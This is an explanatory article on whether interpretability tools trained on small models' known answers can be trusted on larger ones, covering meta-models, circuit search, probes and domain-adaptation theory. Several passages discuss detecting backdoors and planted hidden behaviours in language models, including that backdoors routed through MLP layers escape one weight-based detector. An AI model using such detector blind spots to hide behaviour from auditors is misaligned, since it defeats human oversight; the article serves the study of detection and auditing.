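# Can interpretability tools trained on small models' ground truth be trusted on larger ones?

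## What are learned interpretability tools, and why are they trained on small models?

Interpretability research tries to explain what information a neural network holds and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. Researchers have done much of this work by hand, which is slow. A learned interpretability tool is another model trained to do this work. Its developers collect networks, or pieces of networks, for which they already know the right answers, and adjust the tool's parameters until its answers match. Then they apply it to a target model, the one they want to understand, for which nobody knows the answers.

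Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, notes that anyone who already knew the ground truth about a property would not need a tool to find it. The known answers used to train these tools therefore come mostly from small networks, toy networks, and models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, where they are easy to obtain. The large models that people worry about have no such known answers. Atkinson also observed, in late 2024, that every paper so far on reading weights had used a medium-sized model to study a small or tiny one, and that it was unclear whether a smaller model could be used to study a larger one.

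### What there is to look at inside a model

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output, so they change with the input. A *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger in the input sets off, is always present in the weights. But Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Weight Oracles* that a method working from activations has nothing to detect until somebody supplies the trigger.

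Modern language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Every layer adds its result to a running vector, the *residual stream*, which all later layers read. The model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token.

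A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept. Single neurons often make poor features, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that splits each activation into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a property chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is true, in the activations. Probes take little compute to train, but each one detects only the property it was trained on. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) give this limit as their reason for building a more flexible tool.

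A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that causes a particular behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, works with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that has 144 attention heads, twelve MLPs and roughly 32,000 connections between them. One well-known circuit lets it finish a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on the sentence but overwrite every connection outside the circuit with values recorded on an altered sentence that has a different answer. If the prediction barely moves, the circuit is *faithful*. Khadka scores this as

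f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL measures how far the circuit's prediction lies from the full model's, and KL_cut is the same distance with every connection cut. A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on narrower data after a model's main training. One way to do it with less compute is to train a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen. A suspect model may have an adapter, and developers often build the interpretability tool itself by adding one to an ordinary language model.

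### Three families of tool

A *meta-model* takes another model's weights or activations as input and outputs a statement about that model. Its developers train it on examples paired with the correct statement. A *search policy* takes a map of a model's components and outputs a series of cuts that leaves a circuit. Training rewards it for circuits that are small and still faithful. An *automated labeller* takes passages of text and the activity of a neuron or feature on them, and outputs a short description of that neuron or feature. Its training signal is a score for how well the description predicts the activity.

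The families need known answers at different stages. Training a meta-model in the usual way requires correct statements from the start. A search policy's reward comes from running the target model, so Khadka could in principle compute it on any model. Khadka uses known answers afterwards, to check whether the rewarded circuits contain the components that people had already found by hand in GPT-2 small. Labellers also need known answers for checking, because a developer can score descriptions on a model of any size, but a good score does not prove that a description is right.

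The newest activation readers have also moved away from labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The two train together to make the rebuilt activation match the original more closely. This training doesn't need known correct answers, but checking whether the text is true still does.

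### Why train a tool at all, and why on small models

The argument for learned tools is mostly that they save effort. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) notes that inspecting neurons by hand is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Algorithms can replace the person, but many of them start from scratch each time. Khadka calls circuit discovery "automated, but not amortised" because the work done on one behaviour doesn't help with the next. A learned tool takes a lot of effort to train once, but each later question then takes less.

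Whether training a tool saves computation depends on how many behaviours it is used to study. Training Khadka's policy took about 600,000 forward passes (single runs) of GPT-2 small, and applying it to one behaviour took about 2,500. ACDC, a standard algorithm that tests connections one at a time, needed roughly 8,300 on average across the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison. At those rates, the policy would make up for its training after about a hundred behaviours, but only if the user accepts larger circuits than ACDC usually finds and skips the extra 40,000 passes per behaviour that improve them. Khadka does not claim that the policy saves computation overall.

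Meta-models that take open-ended questions seem to be a better use of compute. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one to read the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model in 10 GPU-hours, and another for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 hours on a newer chip. Users can then ask either one questions in plain English, without building a new pipeline for each question.

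Cost also explains much of the reliance on small models. A meta-model that reads weights needs thousands of training examples, each of which is a whole network, and training thousands of frontier models for this purpose would be too expensive. Kabra and colleagues used about 4,400 toy transformers, each with around 2,000 parameters. Atkinson retrained part of an image classifier 60,000 times. In another of Atkinson's experiments, a meta-model needed more than 100,000 tiny networks before it could reliably tell which of two simple text patterns each had learned. Kabra and colleagues also estimate that feeding every weight into a language model becomes prohibitive once the target network has more than a few million parameters.

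Learned interpretability tools are also trained on small models because the ground truth they need is easier to produce at small scale. That ground truth comes from hand-analysed circuits, networks compiled from a known program and planted behaviours, and some of these exist only in small models.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were treating networks as data before the term "meta-model" existed. Kabra and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Unterthiner and colleagues predicted a network's accuracy almost perfectly from simple statistics of its weights, without running it. That method predicted only one number, though, and did not describe what the network had learned.

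In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) proposed finding backdoors with networks that take another network's parameters as input. They trained one such network on about 4,000 small image classifiers, some clean and some backdoored. It was more than 99% accurate when the triggers were of the kind it had trained on, but they reported only "some success" on unfamiliar backdoors. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases therefore existed before anyone had tried a larger model.

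Langosco also co-supervised a more ambitious attempt, Baker's (2023) thesis *Inverse Tracr*. Baker generated a large set of program–transformer pairs using a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer that executes it exactly, then trained a meta-model to recover the program from the weights. The meta-model predicted up to 73% of program tokens correctly. Baker acknowledged that compiled weights are mostly zeros and very neatly arranged, quite unlike the weights ordinary training produces. Baker therefore also built two further sets of networks that look progressively more natural.

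In 2024, Costarelli and colleagues extended the idea from weights to activations. They fine-tuned a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about what another model was doing. The activation oracles of 2025 are a larger and more varied version of this approach.

Automated labelling began separately with a 2023 OpenAI project, whose procedure Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. An explainer model is given passages that strongly activate a neuron in the subject model and writes a short description of the neuron. A simulator model then uses only this description to predict the neuron's activity on further text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Using GPT-4 in both roles, OpenAI described all 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly.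 OpenAI used GPT-4 off the shelf as the explainer. A labeller becomes a learned tool in the strict sense when its developers train it on such scores.

### Three claims that sound alike

When researchers report that a tool "generalises" or "scales", they may mean quite different things, and a reader has to work out which.

One is *direct transfer*, in which the trained tool works unchanged on a larger target model. For example, *Lookback Lens* (2024) describes a classifier that spots statements unsupported by a source document, using how much each attention head attends to the document compared with the text the model has just generated. Its developers trained it on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and used it on the 13-billion version. The larger model has more heads, so they fitted a simple linear map from those heads to the smaller model's and didn't change the classifier. It helped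 about as much in steering the larger model's writing as a classifier trained on that model. When the task changed along with the model, the improvement was no longer significant.

*Retraining at scale* means repeating the training method on the larger model itself. Karvonen and colleagues did this, building separate oracles for models of 8, 9 and 70 billion parameters and for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They used each oracle only on its own base model or fine-tuned variants of it. The method evidently works at 70 billion parameters, but they did not test whether the 8-billion model's oracle could interpret the 70-billion model's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) retrains only part of the tool, keeping one shared reader for many target models but training a new adapter to connect each of them.

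The most important claim for safety is that a tool trained on *planted* behaviours also finds *natural* ones, which arose in training without anybody intending them. The best examples tend not to establish this. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model report what its fine-tuning taught it. On AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, the adapter got 50 models to report their behaviour at least some of the time. The models differed considerably from those in the adapter's training set, so this is real evidence of generalisation, but only to other planted behaviours, since people had planted the behaviours in all 56.

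Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others, because each varies something different. Direct transfer changes the target model but keeps the tool fixed. Retraining changes both, so the tool can adapt to the new target, provided that somebody can still produce training answers at the new size. Going from planted to natural behaviours may not change the model's size at all, and a tool could pass both tests of scale on planted backdoors while responding only to traces that planting leaves behind. A related confusion is about which model reads the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that success by a fine-tuned specialist does not show that a general-purpose model can read them.

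"Larger" can mean more parameters in the same design, a new architecture, or a more capable model, and in practice these often arrive together. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, comes close to isolating parameter count. A language model with no special training read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a target model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. With the same prompt, it flagged 9 of 9 backdoored versions of the 1-billion-parameter model from the same family, and none of 27 clean ones. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that size was an obstacle. The method did fail without any change in size, catching 0 of 48 backdoored versions when the backdoor came in a LoRA adapter instead of a full fine-tune.

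Switching to a different model family can be just as damaging. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of false answers on one model's raw activations and ran them on another's. The detectors' AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. One pairing was a Llama and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters each, so this kind of failure doesn't require a gap in size.

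Capability is the hardest of these to isolate. A more capable model may hold concepts that its smaller relatives lack, and OpenAI raised the possibility that some neurons represent things humans have no words for, which no set of human-written labels would cover. But when its own descriptions turned out worse for larger subject models, OpenAI instead suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. If so, the problem is at least partly depth, and a test that varied only parameter count could miss it.

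## Where do the correct answers come from, and what is wrong with each kind?

Developers of learned tools get their known answers in about six ways. At one extreme, they build a network from a program, so they know what every weight is for. At the other extreme, they train the tool on targets that require no explanation of the network. Generally, the more certain the answers are, the less the network resembles the networks people need explained.

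### Programs compiled into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, released the compiler that Baker later tried to invert. It takes programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. Their main example computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

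```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, and every dimension has a label. Twelve hold the input tokens, their positions and a constant, and the other two hold the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

Suppose the input is x, a, c, x. The first line of the program becomes an MLP whose weights read the token dimensions and write 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line becomes the matrix that scores how strongly each position (row) attends to each other position (column):

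```
1 0 0 0
1 1 0 0
1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1
```

The compiler multiplies these scores by 100 and applies a softmax to get attention weights that sum to 1. In the third row the scores become 100, 100, 100 and 0, so the first three positions each get a weight of one third and the last gets almost none. The compiler turns the third line of the program into the matrix that writes the weighted average of `is_x` into `frac_prevs`. At the third position this average is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and the full output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

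Compiling involves no training, so producing a label takes little more than writing a program. But the compiled networks are odd. Their weights are mostly zero, as Baker noted, and they keep each variable in its own dimension through every layer. RASP also cannot express the small increases and decreases in token probabilities that make up many real circuits. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. They advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar", since a tool may simply exploit the tidy layout.

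Making a compiled network more natural can make its label inaccurate. Lindner and colleagues trained a compiled sorting network to work with a narrower residual stream. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The original network stored each token's destination as a choice among separate slots, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single number. The program used to compile the original no longer described the compressed network exactly.

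### Networks trained to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes 86 small transformers, each trained to copy the causal structure of a known circuit. The researchers wanted models with realistic weights whose correct answers were still known. Tracr programs supplied the circuits for 85 of the models.

Their method relies on *interchange interventions*. The trainer runs the network on one input but overwrites one component with the value it takes on a second input. The trainer then makes the same swap in the known circuit and penalises the network if the two outputs differ. An earlier version of the method swapped only components with a counterpart in the circuit, so the others could still influence the output unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues' *strict* version also swaps those other components, and penalises the network if its output changes at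 all. They trained their 16 main models until each passed both tests every time on validation data, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

The weights of InterpBench's models look much more like ordinary ones, but each model is tiny and performs a single task. The labels may also be imperfect, because some components outside the intended circuit affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero instead of swapping their values. They concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but researchers widely regard zeroing as an unreliable test. Gupta and colleagues also found that the models had unusually small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based search methods did badly on them. A developer who used InterpBench to choose a method might therefore reject one for a weakness it wouldn't show on an ordinary model.

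Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-2 large, so that part of its residual stream matched a compiled program's. They did this for three tasks: adding integers, counting characters and checking brackets. The model scored at least 95% on each, and adding noise to that part of the residual stream hurt its performance far more than adding noise elsewhere. It still scored 98.5% on bracket strings three times the usual length, but only 0.9% on four-digit sums. The compiled programs couldn't handle some of these harder tests either, but Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model stops representing the program's variables on inputs very unlike its training data. The program is therefore a correct description of the model only on some inputs.

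### Circuits that people found by hand

Circuits that researchers found by hand come from ordinary trained models, which makes them attractive as a test. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, collected six published analyses that describe what each part of a circuit does. Three are of GPT-2 small, and the others are of GPT-2 medium, Pythia-160M and LLaMA-7B. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 study of how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. Haklay and colleagues note that this kind of analysis has typically taken several researchers a lot of time.

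The evidence that these components matter is often good. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran the published name-completion circuit on unseen prompts and overwrote the signals outside it. The circuit gave the full model's answer 99% of the time. The descriptions of what each component does are less reliable. One analysis had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A tool that disagreed with the published label would have scored lower, perhaps unfairly.

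Published circuits have a further problem when the tool is a language model, because the model may have been trained on the paper that describes the circuit. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their automated analyst, had memorised the findings for at least one of the six tasks.

### Planted behaviours, borrowed labels and targets without labels

When developers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what the training data rewarded and can check that the model now behaves accordingly. They still don't know how the model produces the behaviour, so these labels can train a tool to identify what a model does but not how it does it. Each label requires fine-tuning a model or training a toy network. Developers can plant behaviours in any model they can fine-tune, which is why much of the evidence on larger models depends on them. A later section discusses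 whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones.

Some developers take labels from other interpretability tools. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), for example, describes adapters trained on sparse-autoencoder features paired with existing descriptions, many of them machine-written. Such labels are plentiful, but the fact that a tool produced a label doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The trained adapters scored higher than the descriptions they learned from, so those descriptions were almost certainly not the best available answers.

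Self-supervised targets avoid wrong labels because they are measurable quantities, such as the activation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' models learn to rebuild or Khadka's faithfulness reward. Every run of the target model supplies more of these targets, and because they come from the model the developer wants to understand, there is no gap in size or realism. But they check only the reconstruction or the score, and a false explanation may still score highly.

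| Source of the answer | What is certain | Cost of one label | How many exist | Largest model | Difference from ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | The purpose of every weight | Writing a program | As many as people write | Toy networks | Mostly zero weights; a separate dimension for each variable |
| Training to follow a circuit | Matching outputs when components are swapped | Usually 1–8 GPU-hours | 86 in InterpBench | GPT-2 large, with a looser label | InterpBench models are tiny, with one task each |
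| Circuit found by hand | The effects of the interventions people ran | Long work by several researchers | Six in Haklay and colleagues' collection | 7 billion parameters in that collection; 70 billion for Chinchilla | None, but the tasks are simple |
| Planted behaviour | What the developer trained in, and that it appears | One training run | Thousands of toy networks; 56 models in AuditBench | Any model the developer can fine-tune | Narrow extra training, which may leave traces |
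| Borrowed label | That another tool produced it | A run of that tool | Often one per feature | Any model that tool can handle | None; the label itself may be wrong |
| Self-supervised target | The target value | A run of the model | No practical limit | Any model the developer can run | None; nothing certifies the explanation |

### Why there are so few independent labels

One model can supply thousands of examples for a tool that describes single features, but a tool that reads whole networks needs a new network for each example. Kabra and colleagues used 4,400 networks. Making that many by InterpBench's method would take between 4,400 and 35,000 GPU-hours, and the networks would still all be very small. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, an informal proposal for a tool that answers questions about any model's weights, calls training the weakest part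 of the idea, because nobody has a stock of fully interpreted models to learn from. It suggests either planting answers, by training models to follow randomly generated flow charts, or borrowing them, by using the outputs of probes as labels.

The existing labels overlap a good deal. Of InterpBench's 85 Tracr circuits, 59 came from a single earlier collection of programs, and GPT-4 helped write the other 26. InterpBench's one other model implements a simplified version of the name-completion circuit from GPT-2 small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 annotated components, but it builds on InterpBench. Two of the six hand-made analyses concern the same name-completion task in different models. Doing well on Tracr, InterpBench and the newer benchmark is therefore closer to passing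 one test than three, and any quirk of short RASP programs will be present in all of them.

### When several answers are equally correct

Scoring a tool against a label assumes there is one right answer, but there may be many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show this with XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, tried every possible subnetwork, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

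Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. They found 159 such placements, with some for each algorithm, so starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation. In further experiments on simple logic functions, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

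XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them, so it is unusually easy to reproduce by accident. Language tasks should rule out more candidates, but the problem remains in the pretrained models that researchers have checked. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models of between one and two billion parameters on two-step questions, such as naming the villain opposed to the hero of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed likely to switch the answer to the intermediate one (here, from the villain to the hero), then tested all 4,096 subsets of them. All 12 together made the switch for 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each make the switch (3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third). This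 was more common when the model had been less confident of its answer, though Yavuz treats that pattern as exploratory.

The different circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect differences in mechanism, as they did in small transformers trained to use two separate rules. If this holds generally, the circuit used as the correct answer is one of several versions of the same mechanism, and a tool that returns another version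 has not made a mistake.

It may not hold generally. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the same kind of check on its own set of alternative circuits, which were not interchangeable. Copying is also among the simplest language tasks.

Tests of algorithms have a further weakness because researchers usually have to fit a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables before they can swap anything. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In their experiments, untrained language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the name-completion task 100% of the time.

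Allowing only linear maps, the usual safeguard, is not enough, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine testing the false rule that a sentence's verb is singular after "man" and plural after "woman". A model may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and an unrelated one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb and the false rule appears to be true. They found such spurious features in pretrained models for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

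Some researchers do not think uniqueness matters. Makelov and colleagues had earlier warned that an intervention may work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think this disagreement goes away once researchers state what they want the explanation for. That seems right for someone who wants to steer a model on familiar inputs. It is less reassuring for an auditor looking for rare behaviour, because explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree without limit on new data, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. The same paper recommends also running every method on a randomised copy of the network, to see whether the method "explains" that too.

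For learned tools, this problem affects both training and grading. Khadka's search policy could find a good circuit in GPT-2 small and still score lower for leaving out components that people had listed. Rewarding faithfulness instead of agreement with a list doesn't fully solve this. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size, produced by four standard search methods on pretrained models. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the full model's answers less often on unseen prompts. In some of their tests on InterpBench models, where the mechanism is known, a worse circuit outscored the real one.

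## How does a tool's error change when the model it is used on changes?

How much of a tool's accuracy on small models carries over to a larger one depends on how the models differ. Learning theorists study the general problem as *domain adaptation*, in which a rule is trained on labelled examples from a *source* domain and used in a *target* domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and used on a new person's. For a learned interpretability tool, the source is the collection of small or deliberately altered models with known answers, and the target is the large model.

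### Three kinds of shift

Let x be what the tool reads, such as an activation or a set of weights, and let y be the right answer. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives a widely used way to sort the differences between source and target by which part of the relationship between x and y has changed.

In an *input shift*, the tool receives different values of x, but the right answer for any given x stays the same. A larger model can cause this because it has wider activations, more layers and different typical values. New text can also cause it, even when the model stays the same. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes for high-stakes conversations that scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on data similar to their training data. On a different set of conversations, every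 probe's score fell by between 0.20 and 0.28. An attention-based probe scored 0.755 there, while other researchers' probe of the same type, trained on a 70-billion-parameter model, had scored about 0.96. The difference may be due to model size. If so, retraining a probe on a larger model can make it more robust to new text, but this doesn't show whether a probe trained on the smaller model would work on the larger one.

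In a *base-rate shift*, the proportion of positive cases changes, but positive and negative cases each look the same as before. For example, researchers often test backdoor detectors on collections in which half the models have backdoors, but presumably a far smaller share of models in ordinary use have them.

In a *meaning shift*, the same input has a different right answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which might have suggested bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. Deng and colleagues found that detectors moved between language models did no better than guessing, probably for a similar reason, since a direction that marks false answers in one model need not mark them in another. Backdoors are another example. Kabra and colleagues found that a backdoor routed through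 the attention layer leaves a strong trace in the attention weights, but one routed mainly through the MLP does not. Ordinary-looking attention weights are therefore good evidence of a clean network only while attackers route backdoors through attention.

The remedy depends on which kind of shift has occurred. If only the base rate has changed, and the new rate is known, Bayes' theorem gives the correction. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that meaning shifts are generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between x and y has changed in an unknown way. Unlabelled data from the target can't show which kind of shift has occurred, because different combinations of inputs and answers can produce exactly the same unlabelled data (Tasche, 2023). Analysts therefore have to assume one kind.

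### How often is a flag right?

A base-rate shift can make a tool much less useful even if it works exactly as well as before. At one setting, the weight-reading tool that Kabra and colleagues built flagged 94% of backdoored toy networks and 20% of clean ones. If a fraction π of all models are bad, the share of flags that are correct is

0.94π / (0.94π + 0.20(1 − π))

Kabra and colleagues tested 50 networks of each kind, so π was one half and about 82% of flags were correct. If an auditor instead screened 10,000 models, of which 1% were bad, the tool would flag 94 of the 100 bad models and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 4.5% of its flags would be correct.

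| Share of models that are bad | Bad models flagged, per 10,000 screened | Clean models flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,700 | 1,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 940 | 1,800 | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 94 | 1,980 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9 | 1,998 | 0.5% |

AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how common bad models are. If one model in a hundred is bad and the tool catches 94% of bad models, it can flag no more than about 0.95% of clean models if at least half its flags are to be correct.

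Such a tool could still help auditors decide where to look first. In the one-in-a-hundred case, it cuts 10,000 models to 2,074 and misses only six of the 100 that have hidden behaviours. But an auditor could not conclude from a flag alone that a model has a hidden behaviour. The calculation also assumes that the 94% and 20% rates, measured on a small set of toy networks, hold for the models being screened. Nobody knows what fraction of large models have hidden behaviours, so we can't tell which row of the table applies.

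### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a rule trained on the source can do on the target. Leaving out an allowance for finite samples, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the rule the tool has learned, ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target. The distance d measures how differently the rules available to the tool can behave on source and target inputs. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of these rules, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The term λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule available to the tool can achieve.

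The proof is short. Call the best single rule h*.

1. On the target, the tool's error is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the tool and h* disagree.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher than it is on the source.
3. On the source, the tool and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

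The tool's error rate on target cases is at most the sum of its error rate on source cases, ½d and λ. For example, if the tool is wrong on 5% of source cases, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, it is wrong on at most 17% of target cases.

Labelled source examples are enough to estimate ε_S(h). Estimating d requires no labels at all. Ben-David and colleagues do it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the more easily it separates them, the larger the distance. However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. The allowance for finite samples is

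4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each side, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and V is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the tool's rules are. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives V as one more than the number of inputs for a rule that draws a flat boundary, as a linear probe does. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers therefore has V = 4,097. With a million activations from each model and δ = 0.05, the allowance alone is about 1.4, and no error rate can exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 260 million activations from each. For a tool that reads whole networks, an auditor may have only one target example, the large model itself.

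### Why the joint error cannot be estimated without labels

More computation would help with d, but not with λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is always right on both, so λ is 0.

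Now suppose we try to make the two settings comparable by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input. Both sets are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so d is 0 and the alignment looks perfect. But the source's "yes" cases are above ½ and the target's are below it, so any answer a rule gives at a point is right in one setting and wrong in the other. The rule's two error rates therefore add up to 1, and a tool that is perfect on the source is always wrong on the target.

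The same example shows why nobody can estimate λ from unlabelled data. If the target's "yes" cases had also been above ½, λ would be 0 instead of 1, but the unlabelled inputs would be identical, so no calculation on them could distinguish the two situations. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about the equivalent term in a related bound.

A probe that takes 2,048 numbers as input cannot be applied to the 4,096 that a wider model produces, so anyone moving the probe has to map one model's activations onto the other's. The map used for *Lookback Lens* evidently preserved something useful, since the classifier still improved the larger model's writing. Without that improvement, a close match between the two sets of activations would have proved little.

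A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the need for assumptions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without labels from the target, successful learning is not guaranteed unless the source and target inputs are similar and some available rule does well on both. Both requirements remain even when there is no meaning shift. They also found that a popular remedy, giving more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target, can greatly improve results on one problem and badly worsen them on another, even though the learner's data look the same in both.

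Developers can plant behaviours in a large model to get some labels, then use those labels to estimate λ for planted behaviours. They still wouldn't know whether λ is similar for natural behaviours, which was their original question.

Even if λ were known, a high bound would not mean that a tool will fail. The distance d reflects the worst pair of rules, which may be unrelated to the rule the tool learned, and *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes such bounds as loose for this reason. Ben-David and colleagues' version of the bound also covers only yes-or-no answers, so it does not apply directly to a tool that writes descriptions in English.

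Perhaps the most serious limitation for safety is that the bound concerns average error, which can be much lower for a useless detector than for one that catches most bad models. If one model in a hundred is bad, a detector that never flags anything is wrong only 1% of the time, while the detector that catches 94% of bad models and flags 20% of clean ones is wrong about 20% of the time.

### Shortcuts

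A tool has learned a *shortcut* when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training examples but may not elsewhere. Kabra and colleagues encountered one before they built their backdoor detector, when they were training a language model to work out an MLP block's output from the block's weights and input. The language model's accuracy stuck at 45% because it had learned to use the input but not the weights. The residual stream carries the input through to the output, so the input alone reveals a good deal about the result, and a classifier that ignored the MLP's weights scored 45.1%.

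Kabra and colleagues investigated because 45% was a disappointing score. They would have had much less reason to look if the shortcut had produced 99%. Testing on new networks of the same kind would not have exposed the shortcut either, because those networks also have a residual stream.

The same is true of held-out tests in general. Suppose a developer trains every backdoored network for longer than every clean one. A tool could learn to detect either backdoors or long training, and both rules would score 100% on held-out networks made in the same way. Testing on more such networks gives a more precise estimate of ε_S(h), but it cannot distinguish the two rules, because they disagree only on networks the developer never makes. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this danger is part of d, which is large when two rules agree on the source but disagree on the target.

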